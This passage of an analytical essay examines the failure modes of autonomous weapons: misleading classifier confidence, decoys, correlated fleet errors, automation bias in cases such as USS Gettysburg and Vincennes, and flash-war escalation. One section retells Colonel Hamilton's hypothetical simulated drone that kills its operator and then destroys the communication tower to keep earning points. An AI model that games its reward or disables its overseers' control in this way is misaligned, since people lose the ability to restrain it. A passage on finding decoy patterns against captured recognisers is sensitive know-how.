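With the threshold at 80%, a score of 90% leads to an attack. The expected value of the attack seems to be 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4, a gain of 0.5 in units of v. If only 25% of the targets with that score are real, the expected value is 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 4, a loss of 2.75. Raising the threshold to 85% would not help, because the wrong answers also score 90% and would still pass.

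This can happen because the formula for the percentages compares the categories only with one another, and the percentages must add up to 100% even if the object belongs to none of them. Suppose the camera films a combine harvester, which appeared in no training image, and the raw scores are 0 for tank and −3 each for truck and no target. The harvester looks much less like a tank than the object in the first example, whose raw score for tank was 4. But its scores for the other two categories are even lower, so "tank" gets 1/1.1, or 91%.

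Developers can add harvesters to the training images, or build a separate check that rejects objects unlike anything in those images. They can also adjust the scores to match the accuracy measured in tests. None of these steps guarantees that the scores will be right in untested conditions.

### Decoys and camouflage

Enemies deliberately cause recognition errors, in addition to those caused by snow. In Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the image recognition of Russian drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Camouflage of this kind makes a recogniser miss real targets, while decoys make it attack false ones.

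People also fall for decoys, but an enemy who captures a drone can study its recogniser at leisure. Ukrainian investigators could read the maps and targeting code in recovered Russian modules because they were unencrypted. An army with a working copy could test hundreds of patterns to find one that causes errors, and that pattern should work on every drone with the same software.

Most decoys only waste the attacker's drones. A more ruthless enemy could place a decoy beside an occupied apartment block, so that the attacker kills civilians and takes the blame. A pilot might notice washing on the balconies and break off the attack, but a recogniser trained to detect only tanks and trucks would not take the washing into account.

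### Objectives that leave something out

Training improves whatever its designers decided to measure. If they measure the share of correct labels in a set of 1,000 enemy vehicles and 10 ambulances, a recogniser that labels everything as an enemy vehicle is 99% accurate. Designers can count each mislabelled ambulance as 1,000 errors, but only if they anticipate that the recogniser will encounter ambulances.

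The best-known story about a badly stated objective is hypothetical. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing and operations at a US Air Force wing, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defence missiles. He said the drone killed its operator for forbidding some attacks. After it learned that it would lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the tower that carried the operator's orders. News outlets reported that the Air Force had run this simulation. The Air Force denied it, and Hamilton told the Society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, though he called the outcome plausible.

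A small calculation shows why he thought so. If the drone earns 10 points per missile site, finds 10 sites and obeys an operator who forbids half the attacks, it earns 50 points. If it kills the operator and attacks every site, it earns 100. A 60-point penalty for killing the operator lowers that to 40, which is less than it earns by obeying. But destroying the tower instead still earns it 100, because that carries no penalty.

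The problem arises only in software that learns to choose actions by their reward, and only if the training lets it try attacking the tower. A recogniser that only labels images cannot learn to do this. If the drone needs the operator's approval to fire even when the link is lost, destroying the tower brings no reward.

### Updates after deployment

An army that never updates its recogniser gives the enemy time to find disguises that work. But each update partly invalidates earlier tests. If the developers change the weights every week, repeating the 3,000-pass trial for rare errors after every change takes 156,000 passes a year. Rerunning stored images takes much less work and catches many new errors, but it cannot test for conditions that those images don't include.

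Homeland Security Newswire distinguishes static systems, which learn from a fixed set of data, from continual-learning systems, which keep changing in use. Continual-learning systems are harder to certify because they may have changed since they were tested. They can also reinforce their own mistakes. Suppose a drone hits a civilian van that it has classified as a military truck, and the software stores the attack as a successful example. The software will then rate the next van as slightly more likely to be a military truck.

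No report suggests that the drones in the two attacks described below, in 2024 and 2026, learned in this way. Ordinary updates, which developers prepare and install on the whole fleet, are a more immediate concern. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that a software update can change a weapon's capabilities within a week, while an army's rules and procedures assume that equipment stays much the same for years.

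### One error in a thousand drones

Suppose 1,000 crews each encounter one friendly vehicle a day, and each crew has a 1% chance of attacking it. If their errors are independent, they attack an average of 10 friendly vehicles a day, and between 4 and 16 on about 95% of days.

Now suppose the crews are replaced by 1,000 drones running copies of one recogniser, which misclassifies friendly vehicles under a particular combination of low sun and wet paint. If those conditions occur on one day in 100, the average is still 10 wrong attacks a day, but the drones attack all 1,000 vehicles on that one day and none on the other 99.

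Real fleets fall between these extremes, because drones see different scenes even on the same day. If N is the number of drones, p the chance of an error and ρ the correlation between the errors of any two drones (0 if they err separately, 1 if they always err together), the standard deviation of the daily total is

√(N·p·(1 − p)·(1 + (N − 1)·ρ))

With 1,000 drones and a 1% error rate, the standard deviation of the number of errors is about 3 when the drones err independently (ρ = 0) and about 99 when they all err together (ρ = 1). A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 32, ten times the figure for separate crews that err independently.

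A shared fault is also easy to miss in trials. If an army flies all 1,000 drones every day for 30 days, it collects 30,000 results but samples only 30 days of weather. If the dangerous combination occurs on 1% of days, the chance that it never occurs during the trial is 0.99^30, or 74%. Testers would learn more from flying 30 drones on 1,000 different days.

When one crew shoots at a friendly column, its headquarters can warn the others, but a thousand drones launched together may all make the same mistake within minutes, before commanders can react. A commander could send 20 first and inspect the results before launching the rest, which caps the early losses at 20 but gives up much of the surprise. Mixing recognisers from different developers also helps, but less so if the developers trained them on the same footage.

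Crews' errors are not fully independent either. The Patriot crews of 2003 had learned the same habit of trusting their screens. Shared software is also quicker to correct, since one good update can remove a known fault from all 1,000 drones overnight, while retraining 1,000 crews may take years. An error in shared software therefore does much more harm the first time it occurs, but is easier to prevent from happening again.

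### Two attacks reported in 2026

There is little evidence from combat. In June 2026, Alexander Kokhanovskyy of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center told New Scientist about a test two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in which ten drones attacked without a radio link. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that the quadcopters flew to the front and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they sent back no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones inspected the area afterwards and found what he called "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

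The claim comes from one man who sells drones, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Small Wars Journal notes that Ukraine officially fields no such systems and prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack. Without video, nobody can tell which drone hit what, or whether some other weapon killed the soldiers. Even if the drones caused all the damage, ten of them are known to have hit about three targets, and there is no record of what the others attacked.

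A mode that attacks everything in an area depends on the planners choosing an area without friendly soldiers or civilians, and barely on telling friend from enemy. UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, which summarises an Ars Technica article, points to the careful planning this takes and the risk of friendly fire. It adds that nobody knows how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots.

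Because the test was a one-off, one academic inferred that it must have shown people to be militarily more effective. Ukraine's ban could explain equally well why there was only one test. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, has said that Kyiv tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea in 2026, so Ukraine had not given up on such systems.

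Investigators had physical evidence in the other case. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small Russian fixed-wing drone, dived towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, hit the wall of a nearby building and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. A New York Times investigation, which cited Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage, concluded that operators had sent the drone to the station and that its software chose the exact target, probably propane tanks.

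Early reports stressed that the drone apparently had no antenna. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a Polish newspaper report, notes that this alone would not prove the drone chose its target, since it could have been flying a preset route. The code was better evidence because it listed the kinds of object the software had learned to attack. Accounts differ on where the code came from. Tom's Hardware says investigators recovered modules from this attack and from intact drones, while The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* mentions modules from the wreckage of other drones. The investigators were Ukrainian, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Autonomous targeting is the most likely explanation, but independent experts have not confirmed it yet.

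People had chosen the gas station as the target, and the drone made a flight error when it failed to clear a building, so the deaths do not show that the recogniser failed. If the drone had flown correctly, it might have blown up the propane tanks and killed more people. Neither attack provides an error rate, and neither is known to have harmed the side that launched it.

### Whether machines could tell targets apart better

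People also misidentify targets, often because they are tired, afraid or looking at poor video. A drone pilot near the front may see a few seconds of blurred video before the link fails, whereas software on the drone receives the camera's full image until impact. International Business Times Australia reports developers' claims that self-targeting drones can be more precise than a remote pilot. That is plausible for hitting a chosen object, but choosing the right object is a different task, and greater precision increases the damage when the choice is wrong.

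An uncrewed weapon also has less reason to fire early. Larry Lewis, who wrote the Center for Naval Analyses study of the Patriot shootdowns, argues that it can wait or move closer to see whether a threat is real. His argument is strong when the weapon is a drone hunting vehicles, but weak when it is a battery protecting a crowded base, because delay there puts people at risk.

Software may help most before anyone fires. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes how phone locations, recent photographs and aid groups' reports could improve estimates of where civilians are, but people cannot work through so much material by hand in the time available. In October 2021 the officer who led the Army's work on AI-enabled targeting in an exercise called Scarlet Dragon said that AI had cut the time for targeting decisions there from as much as five hours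 to one while improving accuracy. The magazine's report of his claim gives no accuracy figures. Both examples concern software that advises people, so they support the case for autonomous attack only indirectly.

A convincing test would show the same scenes to pilots under realistic pressure and to the recogniser. The scenes would include decoys, friendly vehicles of the same models as the enemy's, and terrain and weather that the developers had never seen. Testers would compare how often the pilots and the recogniser wrongly attacked friends and civilians when both hit the same share of real targets. To tell a 1% error rate reliably from a 2% one, testers would need to show the pilots and the recogniser about 2,300 friendly or civilian objects each, spread over many places and days to reveal any shared fault.

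Armies could gather much of this evidence without risking anyone by flying unarmed drones over real battlefields, recording what the software would have attacked, and comparing that record with what people later established about each object. A lower rate of wrong attacks in such trials, repeated after every major update, would be good evidence for the machine. Drones that fly without a link and explode on impact leave almost no record, so using them in combat will not by itself produce that evidence.

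## Why a human supervisor often cannot stop a mistake

Armed forces usually keep a person in or on the loop to guard against misclassified targets. If the software mistakes a combine harvester for a tank, an operator can look at the picture and stop the attack. But the operator can do this only with enough time, information that does not share the machine's error, the skill to interpret that information, and permission to overrule the machine.

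If each of these four conditions holds in 80% of attacks, independently of the others, all four hold in only 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The operator then cannot stop most mistakes, even though each condition usually holds. If the conditions tend to fail together, all four hold in more than 41% of attacks, but the failures are concentrated in the most confused fights, where mistakes are most likely.

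### What speed does to a veto

The faster a missile approaches, the less information an operator can gather before deciding whether to stop the weapon. Suppose an operator needs 3 seconds to notice an alarm, 5 to read the object's height and speed, 20 to ask another ship about it by radio, and 2 to press the stop button. The slower missile in an earlier example left 40 seconds, which is enough for all of this. With 15 seconds, the operator can read the screen but cannot make the call, and the screen may show the same error that misled the software. With 8 seconds, the operator can notice the alarm and press the button but has no time to read the object's height and speed first.

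An operator with 8 seconds can still veto a shot but has no grounds for doing so, and a blind veto can do more harm than good. The software in the Patriot example raised 4.1 alarms on friendly aircraft and 8.9 on real missiles. An operator who vetoed one alarm in ten at random would, on average, save 0.41 aircraft and let 0.89 missiles through. Unless losing an aircraft is more than twice as bad as a missile hit, the operator should let the weapon fire every time, in which case the supervision prevents no mistakes.

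Even when the rules allow an operator to stop an attack, fear of the consequences may discourage it. If the operator stops an attack on a real missile, everyone aboard learns of the mistake within seconds. In May 1987, two missiles from an Iraqi jet killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark, which had not fired at the jet, and the Navy reprimanded the captain for failing to defend his ship. Officers who later served in the Persian Gulf had this recent example of the danger of holding fire too long.

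### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was using Aegis to defend the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea when it shot down one of the carrier's own F/A-18s. The ships were fighting the Houthis, a Yemeni rebel movement that had tried to hit US Navy ships more than 200 times since October 2023. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation in December 2025.

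The cruiser's crew had hardly worked with the carrier they were defending. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and a shortage of supply tankers had cut a planned ten days of joint sailing to two. The crew had not helped plan the air strikes on Yemen that the carrier launched that evening. Several people in the combat information centre, the room from which a crew fights the ship, did not understand when the aircraft would return or by what route.

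The crew's equipment could not make up for the lack of a plan. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. that night, according to Air Force Times, which drew its timeline from the investigation. The IFF equipment had been failing on and off during the deployment. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists several intermittent faults, including stale IFF data on the screens. The crew did not report these failures properly to their superiors.

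The Houthis hit back with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. Commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the ships, which surprised Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors. When the aircraft were coming back to land, a new watch was taking over in the combat information centre. The crew had reduced the coverage of the cruiser's main radar while a helicopter landed on board, and restored it shortly before the shooting. The radar plane overhead also had a fault. Gettysburg's IFF had failed again, and the people on duty did not know.

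They also believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. Two returning F/A-18s therefore appeared on their screens as "unknown". The crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles, and the captain decided to fire. The first missile left the ship at 11:25 p.m. UTC on 21 December, which was 22 December in the Red Sea.

The two men in the first F/A-18 watched the launch and thought the missile was aimed at a drone. When it turned towards them, they ejected just before it destroyed their aircraft. About a minute later, Gettysburg fired at the second F/A-18. Its pilot accelerated, the missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The ship's crew had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it.

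By then a voice on the radio had said, "Stop shooting at us," and the strike group's lawyer had noticed that a supposed enemy missile was now marked with the blue symbol for a friendly aircraft. The battle watch captain still did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that other calls to cease fire were unheard or ignored. The people who could have stopped the firing after the first launch had several minutes and a clear warning, however little time there was before it.

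### How two false beliefs justified the shot

Some arithmetic shows why the decision could have looked sound from inside the ship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four out of five unidentified objects approaching the carrier are friendly aircraft and the fifth is a missile. A missile never answers an IFF query, and a friendly aircraft fails to answer a working system one time in 100. If an object does not answer, the chance that it is a missile is

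0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 96%

If the ship's IFF equipment is broken, no aircraft can answer it, so silence is not evidence that an aircraft is hostile, and the chance that it is stays at 20%. A crew that wrongly believes the equipment is working will be 96% sure that the aircraft is hostile when it is probably a friend. If the crew knows that the equipment fails half the time, silence should raise its estimate only to about 33%.

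The belief that all aircraft had landed is just as dangerous. A crew that thinks only one unidentified object in 100 is friendly is 99% sure of a missile before it sends any query. Either belief alone would have justified firing, so a warning about the IFF equipment might not have saved the F/A-18 unless someone had also corrected the count of aircraft still in the air.

Investigators thought the crew had enough information to identify the jets as friendly, citing "multiple data points" (The Washington Times, 2025). According to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), they found that people throughout the chain of command missed warning signs, kept their concerns to themselves and relied too much on the ship's technology. They mostly blamed the captain, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent".

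U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group, and, on the cruiser Gettysburg, a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a superior is about to make a mistake. The cruiser's crew therefore lacked information and practice, and they also seem not to have felt free, or obliged, to challenge the captain.

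The summary does not mention the equipment. The Aviationist states that no mechanical failure contributed, but this is hard to reconcile with the IFF malfunction described in the same article. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected ships across the fleet. Another official said the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting faults in Aegis, which is close to the $60 million value of another F/A-18F that the Truman lost on the same deployment.

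Nothing in the published findings suggests that Aegis fired by itself. Gettysburg had a human in the loop, and the human approved both shots.

### USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread correct data. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, after warnings that Iran might attack that weekend, when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. CSET notes that the ship's Aegis system correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing. But the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them. The captain fired two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard the airliner.

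The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the captain decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after he first heard that the aircraft was a possible threat. That is long enough to read an altitude twice and see whether it is rising. One operator also reported a military IFF code, probably because his equipment was still querying the area around the airport, where a military aircraft may have answered. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, who was not in a gun battle, unlike the captain who fired, was following the same airliner and judged that it was no threat.

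CSET presents the case as a bias against automation, which seems too strong. Some of the crew misread what Aegis showed, rather than considering it and rejecting it, and the captain acted on what they told him. The case still counts against the view that a person in the loop always makes a weapon safer, because a machine acting on its own data, with sensible criteria, might not have fired.

The United States expressed regret but did not accept legal liability. In a 1996 settlement it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. Many Iranians never accepted that the shootdown was an accident, and CSET describes it as a source of tension between the two countries to this day. The shootdown may also have served an American aim by pushing Iran towards a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Iran agreed to one about two weeks later, and some historians think its leaders had taken the shootdown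 as a sign that the United States was about to enter the war.

### Kuwait, March 2026

Three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. on 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to a mistake by "Kuwaiti air defenses". Readers could easily take that phrase to mean a missile battery and count the case as another failure of automated defences.

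A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the case no longer thought ground fire was the most likely cause and instead suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reports that sources told The Wall Street Journal a single F/A-18 may have launched three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace.

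If that account is right, one pilot shot down more friendly aircraft in a single engagement than all the Patriot batteries did in the 2003 campaign. The pilot would also have had better means of checking than a missile crew has. A former US Air Force fighter pilot told the magazine that the procedure is to query the other aircraft's IFF and, if no friendly reply comes, to go and look at it. Flying without a transponder, the former pilot said, is no reason to shoot at an aircraft that shows no hostile intent. The former pilot also inferred from the six survivors that heat-seeking missiles had hit the jets from behind.

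Fear probably played a part, since an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port the day before. In June, three men who said they were Iranian pilots claimed on state television that their low-level raid on a US camp had caused the confusion. Binnie (2026) reports their claim in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* and calls the account of the single F/A-18 uncorroborated.

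The American military said in March that it was investigating, but it has announced no outcome. CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* still relied on unnamed sources in June. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) includes losses reported that September, but for the three F-15Es it cites only Central Command's report of friendly fire. The Kuwaiti pilot may also have acted on a false track from a ground radar network, in which case software contributed to the error. For now, the case is a reason not to assume that a machine was at fault whenever air defences hit a friendly aircraft.

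### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers cannot tell from accidents how often supervisors fail, because nobody records the mistakes that supervisors prevent. They can measure this in experiments, although the participants risk nothing. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong recommendation.

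Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked 80 students to watch gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a computer aid that was usually right, and the others had none. When the aid did not flag an event, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed the advice 65% of the time, although accurate gauges contradicted it.

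The Patriot example assumed that an independent check cleared nine in ten of the friendly aircraft that triggered an alarm. A supervisor who followed wrong recommendations as often as these students did would clear about one in three, so 2.7 of the 4.1 false alarms would still lead to a shot. Trained crews may well do better than students, but the students had the correct answer in front of them, unlike Gettysburg's crew.

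In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies, most of them in health care. They pooled a few that measured the effect directly and found that clinicians who got wrong advice from software were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than clinicians who got no advice. The effect was much smaller than among the students, perhaps because clinicians know their subject and have more time.

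The largest experiment on a military task is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with or without a recommendation from an AI or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

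The result suggests that a one-hour briefing on a new targeting system could make an operator worse at supervising it, by making them less cautious and slightly overconfident. But Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the general public, not soldiers, and compared people who already differed in what they knew, rather than training people and measuring the change. Answers also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be, so an army that tells its crews their software is highly accurate may be adding to the problem.

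### The Army's crews and the Navy's crews

CSET's comparison of Patriot and Aegis tests whether an organisation can resist automation bias. The two systems have nearly the same range of modes, from identifying each object by hand to firing automatically. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy has several qualified sailors share the work of identifying an object, and they can do it by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode.

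A Navy training manual from 1991 told crews that their IFF equipment might well be faulty and that they should get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. That is good advice for a supervisor because it gives them an independent source of information. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Crews without time to check therefore had to treat the contact as hostile, even though faulty equipment could explain the missing reply.

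In a November 2024 brief, CSET describes the Navy as biased towards the human and the Army as biased towards the system. A month later, Gettysburg fired on the F/A-18s, and Navy investigators blamed the crew for trusting its technology too much. This does not refute CSET's comparison, since one crew with little joint training may not represent the Navy, but it suggests that a tradition of scepticism towards technology does not protect crews who have not practised it together.

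The comparison also cannot show which service has the safer method, because it rests on a few accidents over several decades and the two systems do different work. Many Patriot batteries defend bases against ballistic missiles that leave crews very little time, while a ship at sea often has fewer friendly aircraft around it. A fair comparison would require knowing how many friendly aircraft each service's crews tracked and how often they stopped a wrong shot.

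### What training and displays can restore

Defenders of human supervision reply that these failures can be remedied, and the evidence partly supports them. Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. In the same experiment, pairs made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. Adding a second person to the same screen therefore may not help unless that person has a different source of information or a duty to disagree.

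Good displays may help more, because they can supply some of the missing information. In the IFF example, a crew that saw "no reply" was 96% sure of a missile. If the screen had shown "no reply, own IFF equipment not working", the crew would have had reason to stay at 20%. Fogarty's report on the Vincennes case recommended that the large screens in the combat information centre show altitude, so that a captain would not have to depend on someone else's reading of a number. Such changes would not slow a crew during an attack, and may save time.

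More information can also make supervision harder. CSET discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot switched off. The cockpit produced so many alerts that the pilots struggled to recognise that the aircraft was stalling. The crash also raised concern that automation had left pilots with too little practice at handling emergencies. A weapon operator who intervenes once a year may lose skill in the same way.

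Pilots of Boeing's 737 Max could override its new stabilising software, but Boeing had not explained the software to them properly, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A stop button on a weapon is similarly of little use to operators who, like the Patriot crews of 2003, do not know when its software tends to be wrong.

Since the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy has spent money on Aegis and started 15 initiatives in its combat training. These should help with the errors it has identified, and the IFF repairs may help most, since they fix the source of the false belief. Neither remedy gives the operator more time to veto, so if the operator has 8 seconds, even a well-trained crew cannot make a 20-second radio call.

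### Who helps and who only takes the blame

A ship may need a human supervisor against some threats but not others. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 200 seconds to cover 10 kilometres, so the crew has time to query it, call the carrier and ask a pilot to look. Against several cruise missiles at once, the crew can do little more than confirm what the computer recommends.

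A reasonable way to judge a supervisor after an accident is to ask whether another competent person, with the same information and the same number of seconds to act, would probably have stopped the attack. If not, punishing the supervisor does nothing to prevent the next accident and may delay finding out what caused this one. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for people who are blamed for a system they barely controlled. The phrase comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

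Blame can be useful, however. *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer errors of both kinds if they knew beforehand that they would have to answer for their accuracy or their overall performance. This supports holding supervisors responsible when they have the means to do better. It does not support blaming an operator who has 8 seconds, because trying harder would not supply the information the operator lacks.

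The case of the Gettysburg's captain falls somewhere between these. Investigators thought he could have understood and reduced the weaknesses of his equipment and crew, but they wrote that his team could not help him regain his grasp of the situation. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote in his endorsement of the report that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved the captain of his post in January 2025, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour. The Navy has not published whom it punished or how.

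The captain's best chance to prevent the shootdown came hours before 11:25 p.m., when someone could have confirmed with the carrier which aircraft were still out, told the new watch that the IFF had failed, and delayed the helicopter's landing or the change of watch until the last jet was aboard. None of these steps needed a fast decision, and any of them might have changed what the crew believed when the two "unknown" contacts appeared.

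## What can happen when two automated forces react to each other

The jets that USS Gettysburg fired on in December 2024 did not shoot back, so the harm ended when the cruiser stopped firing. A mistaken shot at an enemy's automated weapons could draw return fire within a second. *Speed kills!*, by Altmann and Sauer, describes how such an exchange might begin. In a severe crisis, two hostile drone swarms operate close together. Either could destroy the other within the few seconds a missile takes to arrive, so each side's software must fire quickly or lose its weapons. Side A's software mistakes sun glint for the flame of a rocket and launches a "counter-attack".

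Side B's software correctly detects A's launch and fires back. A's software then correctly detects B's missiles and fires again. Better target recognition would make the first error rarer, but it would not stop the exchange once it had begun, since every later alarm is correct. A's records might even seem to confirm that B started it, because B's missiles arrived seconds after the supposed rocket flame.

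*Flash Wars*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, takes the term "flash war" from finance. In a flash crash, one automated trading system reacts to another, which causes a third to react, and so on.

### How replies grow or die out

Suppose each reply is k times as large as the act it answers, whether one counts missiles, drones or damage. Then

nth reply = first act × k^n

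Suppose the two systems produce one reply a second between them and people step in after a minute. If each reply is 10% larger than the last (k = 1.1), the sixtieth reply is 1.1^60, or about 300, times the size of the first act. If each reply is 10% smaller than the last (k = 0.9), the sixtieth is less than a five-hundredth of the size of the first act, and the whole exchange adds up to about ten times the first act.

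The table shows the size of the latest reply after one minute, with the first act counted as 1.

| k | One reply a second | One reply every 10 seconds | One reply a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 304 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 1.2 | 56,000 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

The response rule causes the growth, and speed leaves people no time to stop it. In 1914, Europe went from Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia to a war between most of its great powers in 12 days without any software, but its leaders had time to change course. In this model, when k is below 1, faster replies do no harm and end the exchange sooner.

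k can exceed 1 without anyone intending it. Suppose both governments order replies in exact proportion, ten drones for ten, but their sensors tend to count 11 drones when 10 arrive. Each reply is then 10% larger than the attack it answers, so k is 1.1. Some commanders might also deliberately answer an attack with a larger one, hoping to deter the next.

### The book that cost $23 million

In the spring of 2011, Amazon listed two new copies of an out-of-print biology textbook, *The Making of a Fly*, for more than $1.7 million each, while used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the cause by watching the prices change, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

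Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times its rival bordeebook's, to be slightly cheaper. Bordeebook then set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook charged more because it did not own a copy and would have to buy one to fill an order. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised both prices by about 27% a day.

These rules would take about 51 days to raise a price of $135 to the peak of $23,698,655.93, reached on 18 April. The next day profnath's price was $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed it down to $134.97. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath with noticing the problem.

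Profnath's rule always set its price just below bordeebook's, but both prices still rose because growth depends on the product of the two sellers' multipliers. To make prices fall, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook by more than 21% instead of 0.17%. An army that always answers with slightly less force than it receives can be caught in the same kind of escalation. If its rival answers each act with 1.1 times the force, the army can end the exchange by itself only by keeping its own replies below about 0.91 times the force it receives.

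Either seller could have stopped the rise on any of about 50 days, but apparently neither was watching. A slow exchange is easier to stop only if someone is monitoring it. If the two programs had changed their prices every second instead of every day, the book's price would have passed $23 million in under a minute.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account of the crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of two US financial regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

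Selling under a rule like this can trigger more selling. Fast trading programs bought the contracts and resold them, often to one another, which raised the volume. The fund's program then sold more aggressively, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. If, as a simplification, each contract the fund sold changed hands m times within a minute, the fund would respond by selling another 0.09m contracts. So k is 0.09m, and the selling grows if m is more than about 11. Volume rose far more than real demand did. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings.

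According to the official report, quoted in *What Caused the Flash Crash* (Drum, 2010), the E-mini fell 5% in four and a half minutes. By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The Chicago exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, as it does when a cascade of orders would otherwise move the price too far. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and began to recover.

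The fund's program kept selling under the same rule until 2:51, but after the pause enough buyers returned that its selling no longer pushed the price down. The regulators, quoted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC, CFTC Issues Report on May 6, 2010* (2010), thought a pause gives people time to reassess and algorithms time to reset. This pause lasted only five seconds, so it probably did more to let algorithms reset than to let people reassess.

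Pausing the E-mini did not protect other markets. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. In June the SEC approved a rule that stops trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

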